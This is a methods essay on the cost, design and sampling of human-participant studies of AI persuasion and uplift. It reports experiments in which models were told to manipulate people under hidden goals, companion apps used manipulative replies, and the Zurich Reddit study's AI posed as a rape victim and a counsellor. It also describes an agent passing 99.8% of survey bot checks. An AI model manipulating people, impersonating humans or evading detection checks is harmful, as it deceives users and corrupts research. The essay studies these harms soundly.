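Comparing people with themselves can make some effects detectable in a small sample, but not others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, and tried again. Compared with their own earlier conversations, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Both changes were statistically significant with only about 40 debaters. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Comparing each debater with themselves removed the differences between debaters, but most of the variation in persuasive effect probably came from the people they were trying to persuade.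 The coached conversations also always came second, so extra practice could explain part of any change.

### Answering several questions with one sample

Comparing three assistants with a control takes six groups if each comparison has its own control group, and four if all three share one. At 1,089 people per group, sharing lowers the total from 6,534 to 4,356. But any chance error in the shared control group affects all three comparisons. If its members happen to give unusually low ratings, all three assistants will look more persuasive than they are.

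A factorial design varies two or more things independently. Half the participants might talk to one model and half to another, while a separate coin toss decides whether the model argues with facts or with stories. Everyone counts towards both comparisons, so 2,178 people are enough for two questions that would need 4,356 in separate experiments. The simple reading of the results assumes that the effects add up, so that using facts instead of stories helps both models equally. If it helps only one model, the average effect is too low for that model and too high for the other. The team can test for this kind of difference, called an interaction, but detecting one as large as the main effect takes four times as many people as detecting the main effect itself.

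Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used this design to test two ways of making open models more persuasive. One was further training on about 9,000 successful conversations. The other was a reward model, a second program that picks the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. The reward model added 2.32 points, and the training added a non-significant 0.26. Two separate experiments with the same precision would have needed about twice as many people. The two methods did not interact significantly, but the reward model's effect depended on the model it was paired with. With commercial models, it had no detectable effect in the same study and added 0.80 points in the next one.

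Factorial designs can also make a result less dependent on one model. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) crossed five conditions with five language models in an experiment on choosing books. Each condition had about 400 people, and the share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61%, with a margin of error of 4 or 5 points. Testing only one model with that precision would have taken just as many people. However, each combination of condition and model had only about 80 people, which gives a margin of about 11 points, too wide for most comparisons between individual models.

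### Stopping early or changing the allocation

If there is no real effect, a team that checks for significance at five evenly spaced points in its sample, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will still find one about 14% of the time. Sequential analysis lets the team stop early without raising the false-positive rate. The team decides beforehand when it will look at the data and uses a threshold stricter than 0.05 at each look. With two looks, one halfway and one at the end, a threshold of about 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

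A study that can stop halfway if the results already show an effect needs a maximum of about 1,209 people per group, up from 1,089 in a fixed design, to keep 80% power for a 3-point effect. If the true effect is 3 points, the study will stop halfway 46% of the time, so the average sample is about 930 per group. If the true effect is 6 points, the average falls to about 620. If there is no effect, the study almost always runs to the end and costs more than a fixed design, unless the team has also planned to stop when the study looks unlikely to find an effect.

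Stopping early works only if the team sticks to its plan and outcomes arrive quickly. If the outcome is participants' opinion a month later, recruitment may be over before the first interim analysis. Studies that stop early also tend to overestimate the effect, because a estimate that is high by chance makes stopping more likely. In this example, a study stops halfway only if it finds an effect of at least 3.1 points, so if the true effect is 3 points, studies that stop halfway would estimate 4.2 on average.

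Adaptive allocation uses the results so far to decide which conditions the next participants receive. For example, a team with 8,000 participants and eight prompts could assign 1,000 people to each prompt. It could instead try each prompt on 400 people, drop the worse half, and divide the remaining 4,800 people among the other four prompts. Each of those four would then have 1,600 people, as many as in an evenly divided study of 12,800. The team could drop the best prompt if its early results are poor by chance.

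Changes in ratings over time can also make one prompt look better than another that works equally well. In a hypothetical two-week study with the same number of participants each week, each prompt gets half of the participants in the first week, and the average rating is 50. One prompt is ahead by luck, so it gets 80% of the participants in the second week. By then, a news story has raised the average rating for both prompts to 60. Pooling the weeks makes the prompt with more participants look 3.3 points better. Comparing the prompts within each week avoids this error.

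The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues used a related method to find talented amateurs. In a four-round tournament, 1,154 crowdworkers held 9,475 persuasive conversations. Only the best performers in each round advanced, which concentrated the later conversations on the most promising people. The researchers then measured the winners again in new conversations, which matters because the highest scores in a tournament are partly luck. The winners moved opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen crowdworkers. Selection may not explain the whole difference, since the winners also had more practice, higher pay and larger prizes.

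### Pooling studies and using product releases

The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed also proposed that teams share libraries of tasks for uplift studies, citing "huge economies of scale". Realistic laboratory and cybersecurity tasks are difficult to design, and each team tends to start from scratch. If ten teams each ran the same task with 110 people, the median sample size in those interviews, their combined minimum detectable effect would fall from about 0.53 standard deviations to 0.17. It would fall slightly less if the true effect varied between teams, but that variation would help to show how far the result generalises. However, any fault in a shared task would affect every study that used it. One expert warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal does not rule out uplift on other routes, and ten teams using the same task would all be testing the same route.

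Studies can also share participants. Jordan and colleagues put all six of their experiments in one questionnaire, so 13,163 people produced 78,978 observations. One of their three samples also answered an unrelated researcher's questions about American football. This approach suits short survey questions better than AI conversations, since six nine-minute chats would take almost an hour.

Product releases offer much larger samples. Companies often give a new model to some users before others, and one university researcher told Paskov and colleagues that academics could use these phased releases at little extra cost. If the company chooses the first users at random, those still waiting form a control group, and the participants are people who use the product. Without random selection, the comparison is valid only if the order of release is unrelated to the outcome. That might be plausible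 if the order depends on server capacity, but not if paying customers go first. People still waiting can also use a competitor's model, and the control group disappears once everyone has access.

*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) describes how online services use people's behaviour before an experiment as the baseline. This gives the precision of a first measurement without asking participants any questions, so they feel no pressure to keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. The paper also describes swapping the two groups halfway through, which brings back the risk of carry-over. Usage records can show whether people accept more of a model's suggestions, but rarely whether they now believe something false.

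Outside researchers can't run such an experiment alone. The developer decides who gets the model and when, holds the usage records, and can change the system partway through. A contract can protect the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues note that researchers may lack the bargaining power to get one. Developers also have little reason to approve a study that could embarrass them, so the experiments that go ahead may not be the ones that matter most for safety. Only one of the 16 experts in the interviews worked for an AI company, despite several attempts to recruit more.

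## What participant studies cost in money and time

A design that halves the number of participants rarely halves the cost of a study, because many costs are the same for 50 people as for 5,000. The team has to build the chat software, get approval from an ethics board, run pilots and pay its own staff. The remaining costs grow with the sample:

total cost = fixed costs + participants × (pay + platform fee + model use) / share of data kept

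"Participants" is the number of people the power calculation requires, and "model use" is what the team pays to run the assistant. If a tenth of the data is unusable, the "share kept" is 0.9 and the team has to recruit 11% more people than the calculation requires.

### Pay and platform fees

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues paid people $2.50 for a text conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to change their minds. The median participant took 9 minutes and 16 seconds, so the pay came to about $16 an hour.

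They recruited through Prolific, a crowdwork platform. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers must pay participants at least $8 an hour and should pay at least $12. Prolific adds a fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits and 42.9% for companies, so a conversation that pays the participant $2.50 costs a university $3.33. CloudResearch, which runs a competing platform, charges a fee of 25% or 40%. Its minimum pay is $7.50 an hour, and it suggests that teams pay $10 if they want data quickly.

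At these minimum rates, the same conversation would cost a university about half as much, at $1.65 on Prolific and $1.45 on CloudResearch's platform. Prolific says fair pay leads to better data. It has an interest in higher pay because it takes a percentage, but a persuasion study does need people who read the arguments and answer them. Moore and colleagues excluded conversations in which the participant averaged fewer than 10 characters per message or less than five seconds per reply. A team that pays half as much may have to exclude more conversations.

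Budgets from older studies are a poor guide to current costs because many of those studies used Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026, according to the platform's *FAQs* (2026). Mechanical Turk let researchers choose the pay and added a fee of 20%, or 40% when ten or more people did the same task, according to its *Pricing* page.

### What smaller effects cost

The next table shows the cost of two-group studies at $2.50 per person. The fourth column adds Prolific's university fee and an assumed 10 cents for running the model, and allows for losing 10% of the data. The last column also adds $20,000 of fixed costs, an invented figure that might cover a few months of one researcher's time.

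| Effect (points) | People | Pay alone | All participant costs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 196 | $490 | $750 | $20,750 |
| 3 | 2,178 | $5,400 | $8,300 | $28,300 |
| 1 | 19,600 | $49,000 | $74,800 | $94,800 |
| 0.43 | about 106,000 | $265,000 | $404,000 | $424,000 |

Halving the smallest effect a study can detect quadruples participant costs, because the study needs four times as many people and each person costs the same. The total rises less steeply in a small study, where fixed costs make up more of it. Going from 3 points to 1.5 raises the total from $28,300 to about $53,200, which is less than double, while going from 1 point to 0.5 multiplies it by 3.4. A team that gets ten times as much money for participants can detect effects only about three times smaller.

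The designs in the previous section reduce costs by the same proportion as they reduce the number of participants. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, a study needs 784 people and $1,960 in participant pay to detect a 3-point effect.

Some teams have spent amounts on the scale of the bottom rows. At $2.50 each, the more than 91,000 conversations in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues would have cost over $227,000 in pay. Recruitment may limit the study in the last row more than money does, since it would need more than half of the little over 200,000 active participants advertised in Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast*.

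### Work that costs more per person

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was "pretty costly". If lawyers accepted $200 an hour, a two-hour task for 110 of them, the median sample size in those interviews, would cost $44,000. At Prolific's recommended $12 an hour, 110 ordinary participants would cost $2,640, which would pay for six lawyers. Recruiting students keeps the sample large, but the study then measures how much AI helps law students rather than practising lawyers.

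Training also takes time. The 43 elite debaters whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues coached spent a total of 344 hours in their sessions, roughly as long as the 2,178 chats needed to detect a 3-point effect would take (about 336 hours).

Uplift studies may also need supervision, because people in the control group can open a chatbot in another window. The experts in the interviews suggested monitoring the control group, blocking websites and handing out restricted laptops. Some also proposed introductory AI training for participants, so that the study does not mainly measure who already knows how to use AI. These measures add equipment or staff time for each participant.

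A study that compares an AI with human persuaders has to pay two people for each conversation with a human persuader. According to the instructions in Moore and colleagues' software, a human persuader earns a bonus of $1 for every 20 points of opinion change, up to $5. Prolific also charges its fee on bonuses.

Moore and colleagues paid participants $3.75 for a voice conversation and $2.50 for a text one. The voice conversations took a median of 12 minutes and 13 seconds, about a third longer than the text ones, and the hourly rate was somewhat higher. The team also had to run additional models to screen and transcribe participants' speech and read the replies aloud.

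Voice studies can also lose more people than text studies. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion by voice, 1,082 people accepted the task on Prolific, 870 passed the first attention check, and 616 remained in the analysis. Most of the loss was due to technical difficulties, according to the paper. In the text study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 6% to 8% of participants dropped out between the page introducing the policy and the end.

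These losses cost less than the equation suggests, since Prolific does not charge for people who return a task or run out of time. Under its rules, the voice study would have owed full pay to at most 26 of the people who finished but whose data it could not use. The larger danger is that the results will be biased if more people drop out of one condition than another. The study found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but a p-value of 0.064 hardly rules one out.

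Paying people to fact-check the chats can cost more than paying the participants. Suppose each persuasive chat contains 10 checkable claims and a checker needs five minutes for each. Checking all 1,089 persuasive chats in the 3-point study would take about 900 hours, or $18,000 at $20 an hour, more than three times the pay of all the participants. Having a second person check every claim to catch the first one's mistakes would double the cost. If the team only wants to know how often the assistant makes false claims, it can check one random claim from each of 500 chats in about 42 hours. If a fifth of the claims are false, the estimate has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. But the team then can't tell which participants were told something false, so it can't test whether the false claims were what persuaded them.

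The cost of adding languages depends on what the team wants to estimate. If it wants only an average over five languages, it can spread the same 2,178 people across them and pay for translation, more pilots and fact-checkers who know each language. An equally precise estimate for each language takes five times as many people and about $27,000 in pay. Detecting a 3-point difference between two of the languages, like the one between age groups, takes about 8,700 people and nearly $22,000 in pay.

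### Weeks of use

A nine-minute conversation cannot show whether people come to depend on a chatbot over weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which paired one of three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three types of conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

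Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial, about 109 per condition. The standard for completion was fairly lenient. According to a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), people had to fill in the main surveys, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row, and have at least 10 conversations in their assigned mode.

At $12 an hour, paying one person for 28 five-minute chats costs $28. For 981 people, that comes to about $27,500, not including surveys, platform fees or payments to people who left early. Even at this size, Fang and colleagues' trial had no group without a chatbot, so they could not say whether the chatbot or something else, such as holidays or the season, caused the slight fall in loneliness over the four weeks. Adding a control group as large as each of the three communication groups would have meant enrolling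 about 850 more people at the same completion rate.

Two smaller trials have published their payments. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants received $60 each for trying three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot. Of the 33 who began, 16 dropped out before trying all three. The researchers excluded another four and analysed 13. People who left early received part of the $60, so total payments came to between $78 and $152 per analysed participant.

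*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) tested health chatbots for 28 days and paid participants in steps. They received 36 Canadian dollars for the first questionnaire and 14 days, 57 for 28 days, 72 if they also answered the final questionnaire, and 90 with an interview. The rate for every step was about 18 Canadian dollars an hour. People who stopped partway through a step received nothing for it, which lowered the study's costs. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 28 answered the final questionnaire.

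Retention can be much better when staff follow up with participants persistently. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika, a companion app, with people who played word games. Of 183 participants, 155 completed the study, and 86% of those answered a follow-up survey four weeks later. The researchers sent reminders every day in the first week and every three or four days after that. They also required screenshots as proof of the daily task, let people resubmit invalid ones within 24 hours, and warned those who fell behind. If all 183 people sent one a day, they would produce nearly 1,300 screenshots a week. This follow-up clearly takes staff time, though other differences between the trials may explain part of the better retention.

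If detecting a 3-point effect required 2,178 people to finish a trial at $60 each, their pay would total about $131,000, or 24 times the cost of the nine-minute version. At the completion rate in Fang and colleagues' study, the team would have to enrol more than 5,600 people for 2,178 to finish.

### From design to publication

Moore and colleagues tested a version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025. They collected data from 26 January to 4 May 2026 and released the paper in June, ten months after the model's date. The 255 conversations they analysed took only about 40 hours of participants' time, spread over 14 weeks. Recruitment was probably not the reason data collection took so long, since Prolific says that responses can start arriving within hours. The team ran five different sets of conditions, including one with voice and one in which people discussed a decision they chose from their own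 lives.

Research without an experiment can be just as slow. Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025, released a first version of the paper in March 2026 and revised it in May. They write that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion. A trial with four weeks of use and a follow-up four weeks later takes at least eight weeks after the last person starts, however much money the team has, and better models may be out by then.

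A static benchmark is much quicker to repeat than a participant study. Even at 10 cents an answer, running a new model on 1,000 questions costs $100 and may take an afternoon. A university researcher told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a participant study didn't try some other model. "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run," the researcher said, because testing another model would mean recruiting a new group of people.

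To detect a difference of only 1.25 points in persuasiveness between the new model and the old one, the new group has to include more than 6,000 people, who would be paid over $15,000 in total. The comparison may still be unfair because, as another expert in the interviews pointed out, people become more familiar with language models within six months and perform differently. To rule this out, the team would have to test the old model again alongside the new one, which would double the cost.

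Moore and colleagues used both simulated participants, which are faster to study, and real ones in the same paper. The simulated participants talked to five models newer than GPT-5, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, while the real participants talked only to GPT-5.

### When online studies are cheap

Many useful studies cost very little by the standards of medicine or engineering. The 255 conversations in Moore and colleagues' study come to about $670 in pay, partly because the sample was small. Its main text comparison compared 32 people with a control group of nine. At the same rates, the 1,500 conversations in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study would cost a university $5,000, including Prolific's fee.

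The argument that such studies are cheap holds when they test whether a short text chat shifts ordinary adults' opinions by several points, and the shift can be measured immediately. It is much weaker when they test which of two good models is more persuasive, because the difference may be only a point. It fails for studies of harms that develop over months, and of uplift among professionals whose time is expensive.

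It also leaves out the fixed costs, which may matter most to researchers with the least money. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis, measured how well language models persuade other language models playing invented people. Roy writes that human participants would have been ideal, but cites "practical constraints of time and resources" for not using them. Paying 196 people would have cost about $490, so the software, ethics review and months of work may have been the larger obstacle.

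## Who takes part, and who cannot be recruited

More money buys a larger sample, which reduces random error, the chance variation between one sample and the next. A larger sample does not reduce selection bias, which arises when the people in a study differ from the people the researchers want to describe in a way that affects the result. Random assignment doesn't reduce this bias either, because it makes the groups in a study similar to each other but not to the public.

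Suppose that 30% of the public use AI often, and that these experienced users are harder to persuade. The assistant in the traffic study moves them by 3 points and everyone else by 8, so its average effect on the public is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5 points. If a team recruits 20,000 people through an online service where 90% of participants are experienced users, it can expect an estimate of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 4.2. This estimate is very precise but 3 points too low. A random sample of only 275 members of the public would typically come as close to the true value.

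The size of the bias depends on two differences:

selection bias = (group's share of sample − group's share of public) × (effect on group − effect on everyone else)

The lopsided sample biases the estimate by (0.9 − 0.3) × (3 − 8) = −3 points, regardless of the number of participants. If the assistant persuaded both groups equally, the second bracket would be zero and the lopsided sample would cause no bias.

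A team that knows how many people use AI can correct for some of this by weighting the 2,000 inexperienced participants to count for 70% of the result. The expected estimate returns to 6.5 points, but the interval widens to about 5 to 8, roughly what a random sample of 4,000 would give. Weighting works only if the inexperienced users who joined an online study react like those who would never join one, and it cannot correct for a group with no members in the sample.

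### Paid participants

Most of the large persuasion studies described so far recruited British or American adults online and tested them in English. Uplift studies recruit less systematically. The experts who spoke to Paskov and colleagues had mostly recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media and direct invitations.

People who earn money from online tasks probably use chatbots more than the public does. A sample can match the census on age, sex and education and still contain too many AI users, unless the team also sets a quota for AI use. In one experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants had an average age of 45.6, and 50.4% were female. These figures are reassuring about age and sex, but they don't show whether participants used AI more than other people. Education could bias a result in either direction, since an educated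 participant may spot a false claim more easily but may also follow a complicated argument that someone else would not understand.

In uplift studies, participants' experience with AI can determine the result. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices would probably show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, but might succeed after six months of learning. A study of novices may therefore measure uplift accurately for today's public but underestimate it for the people who worry safety researchers most. Some of the experts suggested measuring participants' skill with AI at recruitment and balancing it across the groups.

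Attentiveness varies a lot between samples. For an experiment in six countries, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a research panel chosen to be representative. To obtain 2,400 usable responses, the researchers excluded about a third of all respondents: 874 failed an attention check, 260 gave written answers that showed inattention, and 78 failed the panel's own standards. The companion study mentioned above recruited from CloudResearch's platform and excluded only 49 of 1,186 people for failing a comprehension question. The checks were different, so the comparison is rough, but paid online workers may well be more attentive than a more representative sample.

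Excluding careless participants is usually sensible. If a quarter of the sample read nothing, a 6-point effect among the rest would shrink to 4.5 points across the whole sample. However, excluding them means the study measures the effect only on people who read carefully, and many real users skim.

Results from British and American participants may not hold elsewhere. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this for Google DeepMind with 10,101 crowdworkers: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favour one option. The control group read cards that also favoured one option. The researchers recorded whether participants strengthened or reversed their opinions and whether they would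 act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference.

When Akbulut and colleagues compared countries on health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than the others but committed to action more often. This pattern would have been hard to predict from Western samples. It does not show that the AI itself had more or less influence in India, because the comparisons pooled the experimental conditions. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions, whatever they had read. Each country also had its own policies to discuss (one of India's was a reform of farm subsidies).

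### People whom studies leave out

Crowdwork platforms accept only adults, so studies that recruit there include no children. Children cannot legally consent on their own, so a team studying them needs a parent's permission and usually faces a stricter ethics review. Parents who distrust chatbots are likely to refuse, which would leave a sample of families at ease with AI. Researchers can study university students instead, but a 20-year-old's response to a chatbot that claims to be a friend is a poor guide to a 12-year-old's.

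People in crisis are hard to recruit because a study could harm them. An ethics board is unlikely to let a team expose someone with severe depression to a manipulative chatbot, and a debriefing afterwards might not undo the damage. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) screened out people who reported mental or physical health conditions or were undergoing treatment, and had the remaining participants play a user in hypothetical scenarios. These precautions protected people, but the screening also excluded many of those whom manipulation might hurt most. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, and they used invented funds and supplements. They left companionship, romance and highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work.

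One ethical way to include vulnerable people is to test a protection instead of a danger. A company could randomly give some existing users a safer version of its chatbot and leave the others with the ordinary one. No one would face a greater risk than before. But this kind of trial measures how much the protection helps, which can be much less than the total harm the chatbot does.

Heavy users of companion chatbots are hard to find in a general sample. If they make up 1% of adults, a study of 1,500 people will include about 15. Only the companies know who they are, and researchers cannot randomly assign someone to have spent a year in a close relationship with a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* instead asked 1,137 online workers to imagine using a fictional companion app. Participants saw either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from real apps, and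 reported, among other things, whether they would want to stop using the app. A lonely person who talks to an app every night might keep using it even if people with no attachment to it say they would leave. Long trials with new users come closer to studying heavy use, but Fang and colleagues required only a few minutes a day, which is far less than heavy users spend.

Busy professionals are missing from these studies mainly because of the cost, and the usual substitutes, such as law students for lawyers, have less experience. It is uncertain whether this leads studies to overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps professionals. Students may gain more from AI because they have more to learn, or less because they cannot tell which of its suggestions are good.

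Researchers cannot recruit malicious actors through advertisements, and a study that helped such people would be dangerous. Uplift studies of biological or cyber attacks therefore use students, professionals or other experts as "proxy attackers". Paskov and colleagues point out that these proxies differ from real attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints. A volunteer may give up after an afternoon on a problem that a determined criminal would work on for months, so the study could underestimate the danger. It could also overestimate the danger if the volunteers are better trained than most criminals.

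Persuasion studies have less of this problem because the researchers can play the malicious actor by writing the assistant's instructions. In experiments on public policy, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition and gave it only a hidden goal in another. Manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of its replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, but participants in the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. These experiments are still only a proxy for real propaganda, because a propagandist could spend weeks refining the instructions.

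### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided recruitment by experimenting on people without their knowledge. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI to answer 1,061 posts through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users.

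*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of their study, argues that earlier experiments were artificial because they used paid crowdworkers who knew they were being observed. After the experiment became public, the researchers defended its secrecy in statements quoted by Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. They wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who consent to a study cannot behave as they would towards a manipulator they are unaware of. They also said that a researcher had checked every comment for harmful content and that obtaining consent beforehand was impractical.

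In *META*, the post that revealed the experiment, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) objected that the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also objected to the researchers' use of a language model to infer some users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

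The commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI content. A university spokeswoman told Ho that this advice was not legally binding. The university later gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

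Some academics thought the university had greatly underestimated the harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had damaged the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

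The researchers were right that awareness changes the result, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found. But this does not justify omitting consent altogether, since people can agree to a study that involves unspecified deception, as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment did. The forum's moderators told members that they would have refused permission, but that does not justify failing to ask. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

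The experiment also had selection bias. Users of r/ChangeMyView have invited others to change their minds, which few people scrolling through social media have done. The researchers also discarded posts that were no longer online, leaving 478 of the 1,061. Among these, 17% of posters gave a delta to a standard AI reply, 18% to a personalised one and 9% to one written in the forum's style. Human comments had earned a delta 3% of the time.

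Deletions alone probably do not explain this gap. If the three kinds of reply were about equally common and none of the discarded posts would have produced a delta, the AI's average rate would fall from about 15% to 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. A more serious weakness is that the study randomly assigned the kind of AI reply each post received, but not whether a comment came from a person or an AI. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* also criticises the lack of controls for bots and trolls, which may have written some of the "human" comments.

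### Harm too rare for an average

Even a perfectly representative sample can miss serious harm if the harm is rare. Suppose an assistant has no effect on 999 people out of 1,000 but raises the other person's distress by 50 points on a 100-point scale. Average distress rises by 0.05 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need about 3.9 million people per group to detect that increase.

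Counting cases is much more efficient. If each participant has a probability p of suffering harm, the probability that n participants all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Participants, with no cases of harm | Highest compatible rate |
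| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000, a team must observe about 3,000 participants and find no cases. The trial by Fang and colleagues, which 981 people completed, could exclude only a rate above about 1 in 330, even if it had found no cases. For an assistant with 100 million users, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 10,000 people harmed.

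The rule assumes that the team notices every case. If it notices only half, the upper bound doubles. The rule is also of little use for harms that happen without AI, since a large sample will include some cases anyway. If 1 in 1,000 people would have a mental health crisis during the study period and the assistant doubles that rate, a study needs about 23,500 people in each group to have 80% power to detect the difference.

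Selection bias can invalidate a sample-size calculation. Suppose the rate of 1 in 1,000 arises because 1% of people are vulnerable and the assistant harms a tenth of them. If the team screens out vulnerable people for their own protection, it could test a million others and find no harm. If it recruited only vulnerable people, it would need just 29 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, but this is the sample an ethics board has the strongest reason to forbid.

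### Answers that people did not write

AI has also made it harder to know whether a participant is a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could complete surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of the data-quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

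Westwood showed that an AI agent can fraudulently fill in a survey when someone gives it the link, but not how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish this from a person using a chatbot to help with an answer, and from an agent that maintains its own account on a platform. They argue that maintaining an account is much harder, because Prolific and CloudResearch track each participant's identity, device and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, which prevents others from checking the results. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

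Prolific also funded a study of how often bots answer online surveys, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, while AI chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures, so Andrew Gordon, the lead author, thinks most of the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

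In a test, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, so every flagged response from the 12 companies might have come from a person. The AI surveys came from only five systems, so the test is weak evidence that the tool would catch an agent built to escape detection. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the tool because Prolific has not released it. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so less selective recruitment could produce worse results.

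People who use AI to write their answers may be a larger problem than autonomous agents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the question. Other fraud does not involve AI. Leib Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found networks of people who share ways of getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts.

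In a persuasion study, the error from false participants depends on how many there are and how they respond. If 1% of the persuasive group are AI agents that report a change of 30 points while people change by 6, the estimate rises only to 6.2. If a fifth are agents, it rises to 10.8. Studies that analyse what people write face a greater risk, because real participants can choose their own ratings but have a chatbot write their text.

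### Participants who already use AI

A control group without AI is becoming difficult to maintain. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that cheating should be a bigger problem than in a drug trial, where the control group probably can't obtain the drug. If the members of the control group who use AI benefit as much as the treatment group does, the measured effect shrinks in proportion:

measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − share of control group using AI)

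Suppose AI raises success on a task from 30% to 50%, but 40% of the control group secretly use it. The control group's success rate rises to 38%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 12. Detecting this smaller uplift takes about 265 people per group instead of 91.

Some of the experts proposed an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Researchers could then exclude them, but this can create a new selection bias. If the people who struggled most were the most likely to cheat, the remaining control group would be unusually able and AI would look less useful than it is. It is safer to keep everyone and divide the measured uplift by the share who followed the rules. If the measured uplift is 12 points and 60% followed the rules, the corrected uplift is 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. The accuracy of this correction depends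 on how honest participants are during the amnesty.

Participants know whether they are using AI. A drug trial can use a placebo to hide who receives the treatment, but most uplift studies have no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People who expect AI to help may try harder, and those who learn that they must work without it may lose interest. Psychologists call these expectancy effects. Researchers can prevent biased grading by not telling graders which group produced the work, but this does not change what participants expect. Expectations distort an estimate of what the model itself contributes, but they belong in an estimate of what happens when a company gives the tool to its staff.

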